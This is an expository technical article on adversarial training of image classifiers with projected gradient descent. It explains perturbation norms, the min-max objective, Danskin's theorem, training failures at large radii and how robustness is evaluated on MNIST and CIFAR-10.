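# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and how it holds up against attacks of a different geometry

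## Adversarial examples, norms and perturbation sets

Adversarial training is a way to keep a machine-learning classifier accurate when someone alters its inputs to fool it. During training, an attack alters the images to cause errors, and the classifier learns from the altered images. The best-known version uses projected gradient descent (PGD), an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging change within a set the trainer chose in advance. This set usually allows small changes to every pixel. Other attacks, such as the elastic-net attack, favour large changes to a few pixels, and many of these changes lie outside the set.

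An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it, though a person would still give it the original label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would change a network's answer. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise did far less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range from black to white, made handwritten digits hardly readable, but about half of them still received the right label. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none correctly labelled.

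### The classifier, its loss and two datasets

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values x, each between 0 and 1, and computes one number per class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit is the predicted label. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is, and is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The cross-entropy is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss.

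Two datasets recur in this field, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. MNIST is unusual because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that each pixel roughly records ink or no ink, and that people can read the digits easily even after quite large shifts in grey level. Researchers therefore use much larger changes on MNIST than on photographs.

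### What the attacker can observe

A white-box attack uses the target model's own parameters and gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume this access and call the assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute and attack that. They also distinguish targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong label.

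In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the real target. This works because adversarial examples often, but not always, carry over from one model to another. Szegedy and colleagues computed examples on a heavily regularised linear classifier for MNIST and fed them to a network with two hidden layers, which misclassified 48% of them. Random noise about twice as strong caused a 5% error rate on the same network. For some other pairs of models, the transfer rate was as low as 2%.

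A decision-based attack uses only the labels that the model returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, a decision-based attack that works on large natural images. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as pure noise, and takes small random steps towards the original image. It keeps a step only if the label stays wrong, so it moves along the model's decision boundary until it can get no closer to the original. On a ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, the median squared size of the resulting changes was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel value, against 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for the best gradient-based attack in the comparison. The Boundary Attack is slower than a gradient-based attack, but it can expose errors that a gradient-based attack misses. This is useful against gradient masking, where a model's gradients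 fail to guide an attack.

### Four measures of a change

If an attacker could change an image without limit, the problem would be meaningless, since replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog ought to change the label. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change δ, the difference between the altered and the original image. Four measures of size are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.
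- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change at all.

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double its ℓ0 size, but researchers treat it as one. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three colour values change, whereas other researchers count each changed value separately.

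The four measures rank the same changes very differently, as a few cases on a 784-pixel MNIST image show.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.3 | 784 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| Every pixel by 0.01 | 784 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 25 pixels from 0 to 1 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| One pixel from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Attacks under an ℓ∞ limit can change any number of pixels, and they typically spread a faint pattern over the whole picture. An ℓ0 limit restricts only how many pixels change, so an attacker can turn a few of them all the way from black to white. The ℓ1 norm is often treated as the practical stand-in for ℓ0, since an attacker under an ℓ1 limit may concentrate the whole perturbation in a few pixels.

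The ℓ1 limit does not, however, force an attack to concentrate its changes in a few coordinates. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran three ℓ1 attacks on ordinary models while also capping the change to each coordinate. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ1 budget of 4, one attack fooled a standard network on 96% of images without a cap and on 93% with a cap of 16/255, which requires the attack to change at least 64 coordinates to use the full budget. The cap's effect varied more among adversarially trained models. ℓ1 attacks therefore only tend to be sparse, and finding out how sparse one is requires examining the changes it produced.

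### Balls and perturbation sets

The perturbation set, written S, is the set of changes that an attacker may make to an image. The most common choice is a ball, which contains all changes whose size in the chosen norm is at most the radius ε. The altered image must also remain valid, with every pixel between 0 and 1. A model is robust at an image x if it gives the correct label to x + δ for every δ in S. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) define the adversarial error rate as the share of inputs for which at least one change in S causes a mistake. Nobody can try every change in S, so researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, norm and radius. Robust accuracy stays the same or falls when the attack is stronger.

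On MNIST, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 contains the change in the first row of the table, which has an ℓ1 size of 235.2 and an ℓ2 size of 8.4. Every image allows some change of exactly this size, because any pixel value between 0 and 1 can move by 0.3 in at least one direction. The ball excludes the change in the last row, which turns one black pixel white, because its size is 1 in all four measures and the limit is 0.3. The ball therefore allows changes with an ℓ1 size more than two hundred times that of a change it excludes.

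The largest ℓ1 ball that fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 also has radius 0.3, which is less than a third of one pixel's range. No single pixel can change by more than the sum of all the changes, so every change of ℓ1 size 0.3 or less lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. With a larger ℓ1 budget, an attacker can leave the ℓ∞ ball by putting all of the change on one pixel. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits has the same radius, for the same reason. Perfect ℓ∞ robustness at 0.3 therefore guarantees almost nothing by itself about sparse changes. A particular model may resist some of them, but that has to be established separately.

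Croce and Hein (2019) state in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* that, with d pixel values, neither ball contains the other whenever the ℓ1 radius lies between ε and d times ε, where ε is the ℓ∞ radius. That range is 0.3 to 235.2 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, and about 0.03 to 96 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The balls overlap around the origin, but for the normally trained models and radii that Croce and Hein used, no adversarial example from the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attack fell inside the other norm's ball.

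### A linear classifier under two budgets

The effect of an attack depends on both the geometry of the perturbation set and how the model responds to a perturbation. For a linear classifier, this response can be calculated exactly. Let the score of an image x be w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant, and let a positive score mean the correct class. A change δ moves the score by w·δ, and the attacker wants to push the score below zero.

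Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each pixel may move by up to ε regardless of the others. The best attack moves every pixel by the full amount against the sign of its weight, and the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, that is, ε‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ1 budget of ε the pixels compete for one total. Each unit of change spent on pixel i moves the score by |wᵢ|, so the best attack spends everything on the pixel with the largest weight, and the score falls by ε‖w‖∞. The norm that applies to the weights is called the dual of the norm that limits the change: ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. (These are the largest possible shifts. Where a pixel already sits at 0 or 1 the attack may have less room.)

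Suppose two classifiers on 784 pixels both give an image a score of 1. The first has a weight of 0.01 on every pixel, so its weights sum to 7.84. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can move its score by 2.35, which is enough to make it fail, while an ℓ1 budget of 1 can move it by only 0.01. An ℓ1 attack would need a budget of more than 100 to succeed. The second classifier has a weight of 2 on one pixel and zeros elsewhere. The same ℓ∞ budget can move its score by only 0.6, so it survives that attack, but the ℓ1 budget can move it by 2. An ℓ1 budget of just over 0.5, half the range of one pixel, is enough to make it fail.

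The ℓ∞ half of this calculation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who used it to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the average weight stays the same, the shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ size of the change does not. They tested this on a logistic regression model, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, trained to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. Perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

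There is evidence for the ℓ1 half from outside image recognition. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) studied spam filters and malicious-PDF detectors, where an attacker prefers to alter as few words or keywords as possible. In theory, the best protection against such an ℓ1 attacker is a training penalty on the largest weight, which evens the weights out. Of the five linear classifiers they compared, the one with this penalty lost performance most slowly as the number of altered features grew. They measure evenness as ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞), which is 1 for the first classifier above and 1/784 for the second.

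Deep networks are not linear overall, but the example still applies locally to those built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks are exactly linear within small regions around most inputs. Inside such a region, Croce and Hein compute the distance to the decision boundary by the same rule, dividing the gap between two classes' scores by the dual norm of the difference between the classes' weights.

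### What the norm stands in for

Researchers limit perturbations with a norm, though no attacker is bound by one. A norm is easy to compute, and it substitutes for a condition that is not easy to compute, namely that a person would not change the image's label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this substitute on MNIST by making small changes meant to alter what people see. An automated method changed the label people gave to 21% of the images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Changes made by hand at 0.4 did so for 88%. In one case, altering 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

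A model can misclassify such images because it is robust. One model in the study was provably correct on 87% of test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made images, because it kept the original label even when the digit had become a different one. If the radius is too large, a model must therefore give wrong answers to count as robust, and if it is too small, the set leaves out real adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

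The norms are no better at measuring whether people notice a change at all, which is a stricter test than whether the label stays the same. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had 42 participants increase a change to a photograph until they could just see it. For a panda, the median participant noticed a change to 96 scattered pixels at an ℓ1 size of 8,928, on a scale of 0 to 255 per colour value. A typical gradient-based pattern, spread over the whole picture, had to reach about 1,069,000 before the median participant noticed it. The position of the change also mattered. When 288 colour values were changed in a picture of a cat, people detected the change at a strength of 37 around the eyes and 62 when it was scattered at random, although every ℓp norm gives the two patterns the same size at equal strength.

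The set and radius have to be chosen before a model can be trained or judged. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD training standard, specifies S before asking how to train for it. It takes the ℓ∞ ball as a natural starting point and leaves fuller notions of visual similarity to later research. Many other researchers have chosen with less thought. Sen and colleagues looked at 27 heavily cited papers that used pixel norms in attacks and found that half did so because earlier papers had.

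## Training a network with projected gradient descent

Once the trainer has chosen a perturbation set S, the aim is to find parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst change in S. Mądry and colleagues write this aim as a single expression:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and E for the average over the images the network will receive. Ordinary training minimises the same average with δ fixed at zero. Statisticians have studied such min-max problems since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

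The inner problem is the maximization. It keeps the network fixed and searches for the change to an image that raises the loss the most, so solving it amounts to attacking the network. The outer problem is the minimization, which trains the network by adjusting its parameters to reduce that maximum loss. If the maximum loss at an image is close to zero, no change in S can fool the network there, whatever method an attacker uses. This guarantee requires the true maximum, because a weak attack finds a lower loss and makes the network look more robust than it is.

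### The attack and the update

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, approximates the inner problem in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel by the full radius ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. Haldar and Song (2023) show in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* that this step finds the exact worst case for linear and logistic regression. The loss of a deep network can curve inside the ball, so a single long step may miss the maximum. PGD takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one.

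For an ℓ∞ ball, one round of PGD training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each altered image, and move every pixel by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the set: return any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and any pixel below 0 or above 1 to that limit.
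4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the final altered images, and change the parameters to lower the loss.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values (0.50, 0.20), and the radius is 0.3. The first pixel can range from 0.20 to 0.80. The second can range from 0 to 0.50, because its lower limit would be −0.10 but pixel values cannot be negative. Suppose also that the random start is (0.62, 0.05) and that the loss rises when the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker, so the gradient signs are (+, −). With a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.72, −0.05), which the projection corrects to (0.72, 0). The second leads to (0.82, −0.10), which becomes (0.80, 0). Both pixels are now at their limits, so further steps change nothing unless a gradient sign flips.

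Mądry and colleagues use the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. During training, they run PGD from only one starting point per image in each pass through the data, since the next pass uses a new random one.

### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Step 5 treats the altered image like any other training image. But the worst change depends on the parameters, so a different change may be the worst after the update. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about functions defined by a maximum, gives conditions under which the trainer can ignore this dependence.

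Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any change δ in S can cause at one image. The theorem requires that S be closed and bounded and that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ exist and be continuous in both θ and δ. The directional derivative of φ along h is then the largest value of h · ∇L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ that attain the maximum loss, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to θ. If only one change attains it, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the ordinary loss at that change. If an attack finds this change, the gradient there gives the correct direction for the update.

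Mądry and colleagues also stated, as a corollary, that the gradient at any exact maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss φ decreases, as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. The original proof establishes that φ rises when the parameters move along the gradient, but this does not imply that φ falls when they move the opposite way, because another perturbation may produce the same maximum loss.

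When two changes to an image tie for the highest loss, a gradient step computed from only one of them can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose a network has two parameters, both currently zero, and the loss differs from its present value by 2θ₁ + θ₂ under the first change and by −θ₁ + θ₂ under the second. If an attack finds the first change, the gradient is (2, 1), and a descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves the parameters to (−0.2, −0.1). The loss then falls by 0.5 under the first change but rises by 0.1 under the second, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller step in the same direction would also increase it, whereas moving to (0, −0.1) would have lowered both losses.

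Ties of this kind are a practical concern because PGD runs from different starting points typically end at different changes to the image with similar losses, as Cevher shows in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Latorre and colleagues proposed using several adversarial examples for each image. Their method, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it, searches for the combination of the examples' gradients that best approximates the steepest descent direction. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster than PGD early in training. But Latorre and colleagues report that PGD still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values, and that current theory cannot explain why.

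Two other assumptions fail. The first is differentiability, since the gradient of a ReLU jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because these points form a set of measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one. The second is that PGD solves the inner problem, when the local maxima it finds may not be global. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the global one within some smaller set, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that set. This is limited reassurance, since real attackers can search all of S. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a one-layer ReLU network with a single data point, in which a poor solution to the inner problem produces a gradient of zero and training stops.

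Even if the network were smooth, the gradient of the worst-case loss could jump when a tiny change in the parameters makes a distant perturbation the new worst case, as Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. Their bound on the size of the jump grows in proportion to ε. The argument for the update rule is therefore mainly empirical. When Mądry and colleagues trained with it, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

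### Whether PGD finds the worst change

The inner problem looks hard because the loss can have many local maxima inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues examined these maxima by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images and running it until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. The loss dipped along the line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

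From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks on the same set. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist.

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of PGD missing an error. They attacked a small network on an image of an eight, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, 200 PGD steps and 10 random starts. The network still classified the image correctly after the worst change that PGD found, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two. Closely grouped losses therefore show that PGD is consistent from one start to the next, but not that it has reached the global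 maximum.

The loss is another source of error. Adversarial training uses cross-entropy in place of the number of misclassified images because that count gives no useful gradient. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace weaknesses of adversarial training to this substitution. Suppose there are three classes, and one change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. The cross-entropy is 0.92, and the network still classifies the image correctly. Another change gives the correct class 0.45 and the others 0.50 and 0.05. The cross-entropy falls to 0.80, but the network now misclassifies the image. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would end with the first change and miss the error. Robey and colleagues instead have the attack maximise the highest wrong logit minus the correct one,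 while training still minimises cross-entropy.

### Steps, capacity and single-step training

The number and size of the steps determine how far the attack can move within the ball. For MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel's value can therefore move by up to 0.4, enough to reach either limit from its original value but not to cross the full width of 0.6. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, set the step size to 2ε/40, where ε is the radius, so that every pixel could reach every permitted value. For CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255, so a pixel's value can move by up to 14/255, less than the full width of 16/255.

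The network also needs enough capacity, that is, enough units and parameters to represent a complicated decision boundary. It has to separate the whole boxes around the training images, whereas an ordinary classifier only has to separate the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits in ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3% on unaltered images, but only from 43.7% to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

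Training on FGSM examples takes much less computation, since each needs only one gradient, but it failed at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the wide network trained this way classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly and 0.0% of PGD examples. Its accuracy was higher on FGSM examples than on unaltered images (90.3%). Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to anything else. At small radii the loss is often close to linear inside the ball, so FGSM and PGD find similar examples and training on FGSM examples can work.

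### The collapse at radius 0.4

Sharma and Chen retrained the MNIST model at ten radii and tested each version with the same kind of PGD attack they had trained it on.

| Training radius | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under PGD | Percentage points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% | 3.85 |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% | 6.35 |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% | 7.02 |
| 0.4 | 11.35% | 11.35% | none |
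| 0.5 | 11.35% | 11.35% | none |

The results at larger radii were the same, except for 10.28% at 0.7. These percentages match the shares of ones and sevens in the MNIST test set (1,135 and 1,028 of 10,000 images), so each failed network was almost certainly giving every image the same label. Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 is the largest radius at which this model can be trained.

No training method could have done better at a radius of 0.5 or more. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniformly grey image. A classifier must give that image one label, which can be right for only one class. Mądry and colleagues used this to criticise an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. Such a result shows that the attack was weak, since a stronger one could have used grey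 images to fool any classifier.

This argument does not apply at 0.4, where a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6. If every pixel were purely black or white, a cut-off at 0.5 would restore the original image exactly. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to black or white, and the model trained with PGD at 0.3 does learn thresholds. The collapse at 0.4 could therefore be a failure of optimisation.

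Interval bound propagation, the training method that Gowal and colleagues studied, provides evidence for this. It replaces the search for a bad change with a calculation that covers all permitted changes at once. The method treats each pixel as an interval and computes lower and upper bounds on the value of every unit in the network. In the two-pixel image above, the intervals are 0.20 to 0.80 and 0 to 0.50. A unit that doubles the first pixel and subtracts the second must lie between −0.10 and 1.60, and a ReLU turns this into 0 to 1.60. After the last layer, if the lower bound on the correct class's logit exceeds the upper bound on every other logit, no change in the ball can cause an error. The intervals are often wider than necessary, so the method may fail to prove that a robust prediction is robust, but any proof it does give is valid.

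With this training, Gowal and colleagues proved that changes of up to 0.3 could cause errors on at most 8.05% of MNIST test images. This bound is lower than the 10.7% error rate that Mądry and colleagues measured under their own strongest attack, although the networks differed. The provably robust model in the study by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, described earlier, shows that a network can resist changes of 0.4 on most digits. The collapse therefore occurred because training failed to find such a network. That robustness may not be desirable, though, because changes of 0.4 can alter the digit that people see.

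Work by Liu and colleagues suggests why training gets stuck. Consider a classifier with one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative. At θ = 0 the classifier ignores its input and the loss is 0.69. With a radius of 0.6, the attacker can move the input anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6, and a weight of −2 lowers the worst-case loss to 0.37. With a radius of 1.2, the input can become −0.2, and the same weight raises the worst-case loss to 0.91. The best choice is then θ = 0. Liu and colleagues prove that the best weights for a linear classifier are always zero once the radius is large enough.

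A deep network starts with small weights, close to this useless solution. When Liu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at different radii, larger radii gave smaller gradients in the first 2,000 updates, and the parameters stayed near their starting values. Large radii also make dead ReLU units more likely. These units output zero for every image, so no attack affects them. If all the units in one layer die, the output no longer depends on the image, and no gradient reaches the layers before it. This happens most often in narrow networks, which may explain why Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse.

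The usual remedy is to start with a small radius and increase it during training. Gowal and colleagues found they had to start at zero and raise the radius slowly. Liu and colleagues recommend repeatedly raising and lowering the radius after a warm-up. Sharma and Chen don't mention using such a schedule, so their experiment does not show whether PGD training with one could succeed at a radius of 0.4.

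### The recipe in 2025 and 2026

The basic method has changed little. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) train CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using a 10-step attack that adjusts its own step size. The default optimiser for the outer problem is still stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters from one small batch at a time. The choice of optimiser matters because gradients are larger and vary more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, as Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues report in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*. When Yan and colleagues compared optimisers on a standard 18-layer network, SGD reached 45.81% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, while AdamW, a popular optimiser that scales each parameter's update separately, reached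 39.64%.

Both figures come from the best point in training. By the last epoch, the SGD-trained network's accuracy under attack had dropped from 45.81% to 41.73%, while its accuracy on unaltered images had risen from 78.60% to 82.37%. This is known as robust overfitting, in which robustness to attacks on new images declines while training continues to reduce the adversarial loss on the training images. The common remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the best version of the network. Yan and colleagues caution that this selection may bias the reported result. Cevher's slides show no robust overfitting when the attack maximises the gap between logits, as Robey and colleagues propose.

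Overfitting is not always harmful. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) study a simplified transformer, a network that weighs the parts of an image against one another. They prove that it can fit its training data almost perfectly under attack and still be robust on new images if the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise. The guarantee weakens as the radius approaches the strength of the signal. The proof assumes artificial data, so it does not justify skipping early stopping on photographs.

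The TRADES loss is a widely used alternative to training only on adversarial examples. It adds two terms:

cross-entropy on the original image + β × the largest divergence between the predictions for the original and the altered image

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 after the attack. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with β = 6, a common setting, the total is about 1.46. PGD training would use only the cross-entropy on the altered image, 0.51. β lets the trainer choose how much accuracy on ordinary images to give up for stability under attack. The divergence is at its minimum at the original image, so its gradient there is zero and the attack has to start slightly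 away from that image.

Either loss can be combined with other techniques, several of which *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes. One is to train on extra images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Adversarial training has a much larger gap between training and test performance than ordinary training, and Liu and colleagues note that additional images can narrow it. Another technique perturbs the network's weights as well as the image, and updates the parameters to keep the loss low under both. The method *S2O* introduces adds a penalty on correlations between the weights.

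The attack accounts for most of the computation in training. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the parameter update requires one more of each. Training with K steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is 8 times for the original CIFAR-10 recipe, 11 times for a 10-step attack and 41 times for the MNIST recipe. Over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a 10-step attack raises the number of forward-backward passes from 5 million to 55 million.

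The most direct way to speed up training is to use fewer attack steps, and single-step training with a random start can work at moderate radii. It is still prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD suddenly collapses while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high, so trainers need to keep checking with a multi-step attack. Haldar and Song train a second network to produce the perturbations, which avoids repeated gradient calculations for each new image. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2023) saves time by selecting a small, representative subset of the training data, so there are fewer images to attack.

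## Checking robustness inside the trained norm

A network's measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. If an attack fools the network on 3,000 of 10,000 images, the true value is at most 70%. A stronger attack may find changes that fool the network on some of the other 7,000, just as an exhaustive search found the error that PGD had missed on the image of an eight. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

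Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. It counts only the images for which a proof, for instance by interval bound propagation, shows that no change in S causes a misclassification, so no future attack confined to S can lower it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report 93.32% certified accuracy and 93.96% accuracy under attack for an MNIST network trained to allow such proofs. That leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images neither proven robust nor successfully attacked.

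### The 2017 results

Most networks have no useful certificate, so researchers tighten the upper bound by strengthening the attack until accuracy stops falling. They give it more steps, restart it from other random points, change the loss it maximises and try examples computed on other models. Mądry and colleagues did all of this to their own networks. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, they obtained these results:

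| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| PGD on the gap between logits | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| PGD from a separately trained copy | 100 | 20 | 95.7% |
| FGSM from a network of another design | 1 | – | 95.4% |

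Under the attack used in training, which takes 40 steps from one random start, accuracy is 93.2%. With 100 steps and 20 starts, counting an image as an error if any start succeeds, accuracy falls to 89.3%. The stronger attack computes fifty times as many gradients and finds about 390 more errors. Restarts contribute more to this increase than extra steps do. Although the final losses from different starts are close together, a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the label of an image near the decision boundary.

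Maximising the gap between logits was slightly less effective than maximising cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy attack does not seem to have missed many errors in this network.

On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, attacks did far more damage to the wide network:

| Attack | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | 45.8% |
| PGD on the gap between logits | 30 | 46.8% |
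| PGD from a separately trained copy | 7 | 64.2% |
| PGD from an ordinarily trained copy | 7 | 86.0% |

The network was trained against the seven-step attack, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated its robustness by at least 4.2 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because other settings did not lower the accuracy much further.

Transfer attacks help check whether the target's gradients are misleading. An attacker with full access to the target should do at least as well as one who works from a substitute, so a transfer attack that beats a comparable white-box attack suggests that they are. On CIFAR-10, the white-box attacks were clearly stronger. On MNIST, FGSM examples from another network reduced accuracy slightly more than the target's own (to 95.4% against 95.6%), but white-box PGD was stronger than both. Examples from an ordinarily trained copy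 of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the target's accuracy by only 1.3 points, whereas examples from a second PGD-trained copy lowered it by 23.1, so a transfer test that uses only ordinarily trained networks reveals very little.

Each row in the two tables also covers only one attack, while a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack succeeds on the first three and another on the third, fourth and fifth. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but 50% when the attacker can use both. A sound evaluation counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

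### Beyond the training radius

Mądry and colleagues also attacked the same trained networks at different radii. Accuracy at smaller radii was at least as high as at the training radius. On MNIST, it dropped sharply soon after the radius passed 0.3.

The thresholds this network learns probably explain the drop. Suppose a unit in its first layer does not respond to pixel values below 0.35. Raising a black pixel to 0.30 then has no effect on the unit, but at a radius of 0.36 an attacker can push every black pixel in the image past the threshold at once. Training did not prepare the network for this, because it never included a change larger than 0.3.

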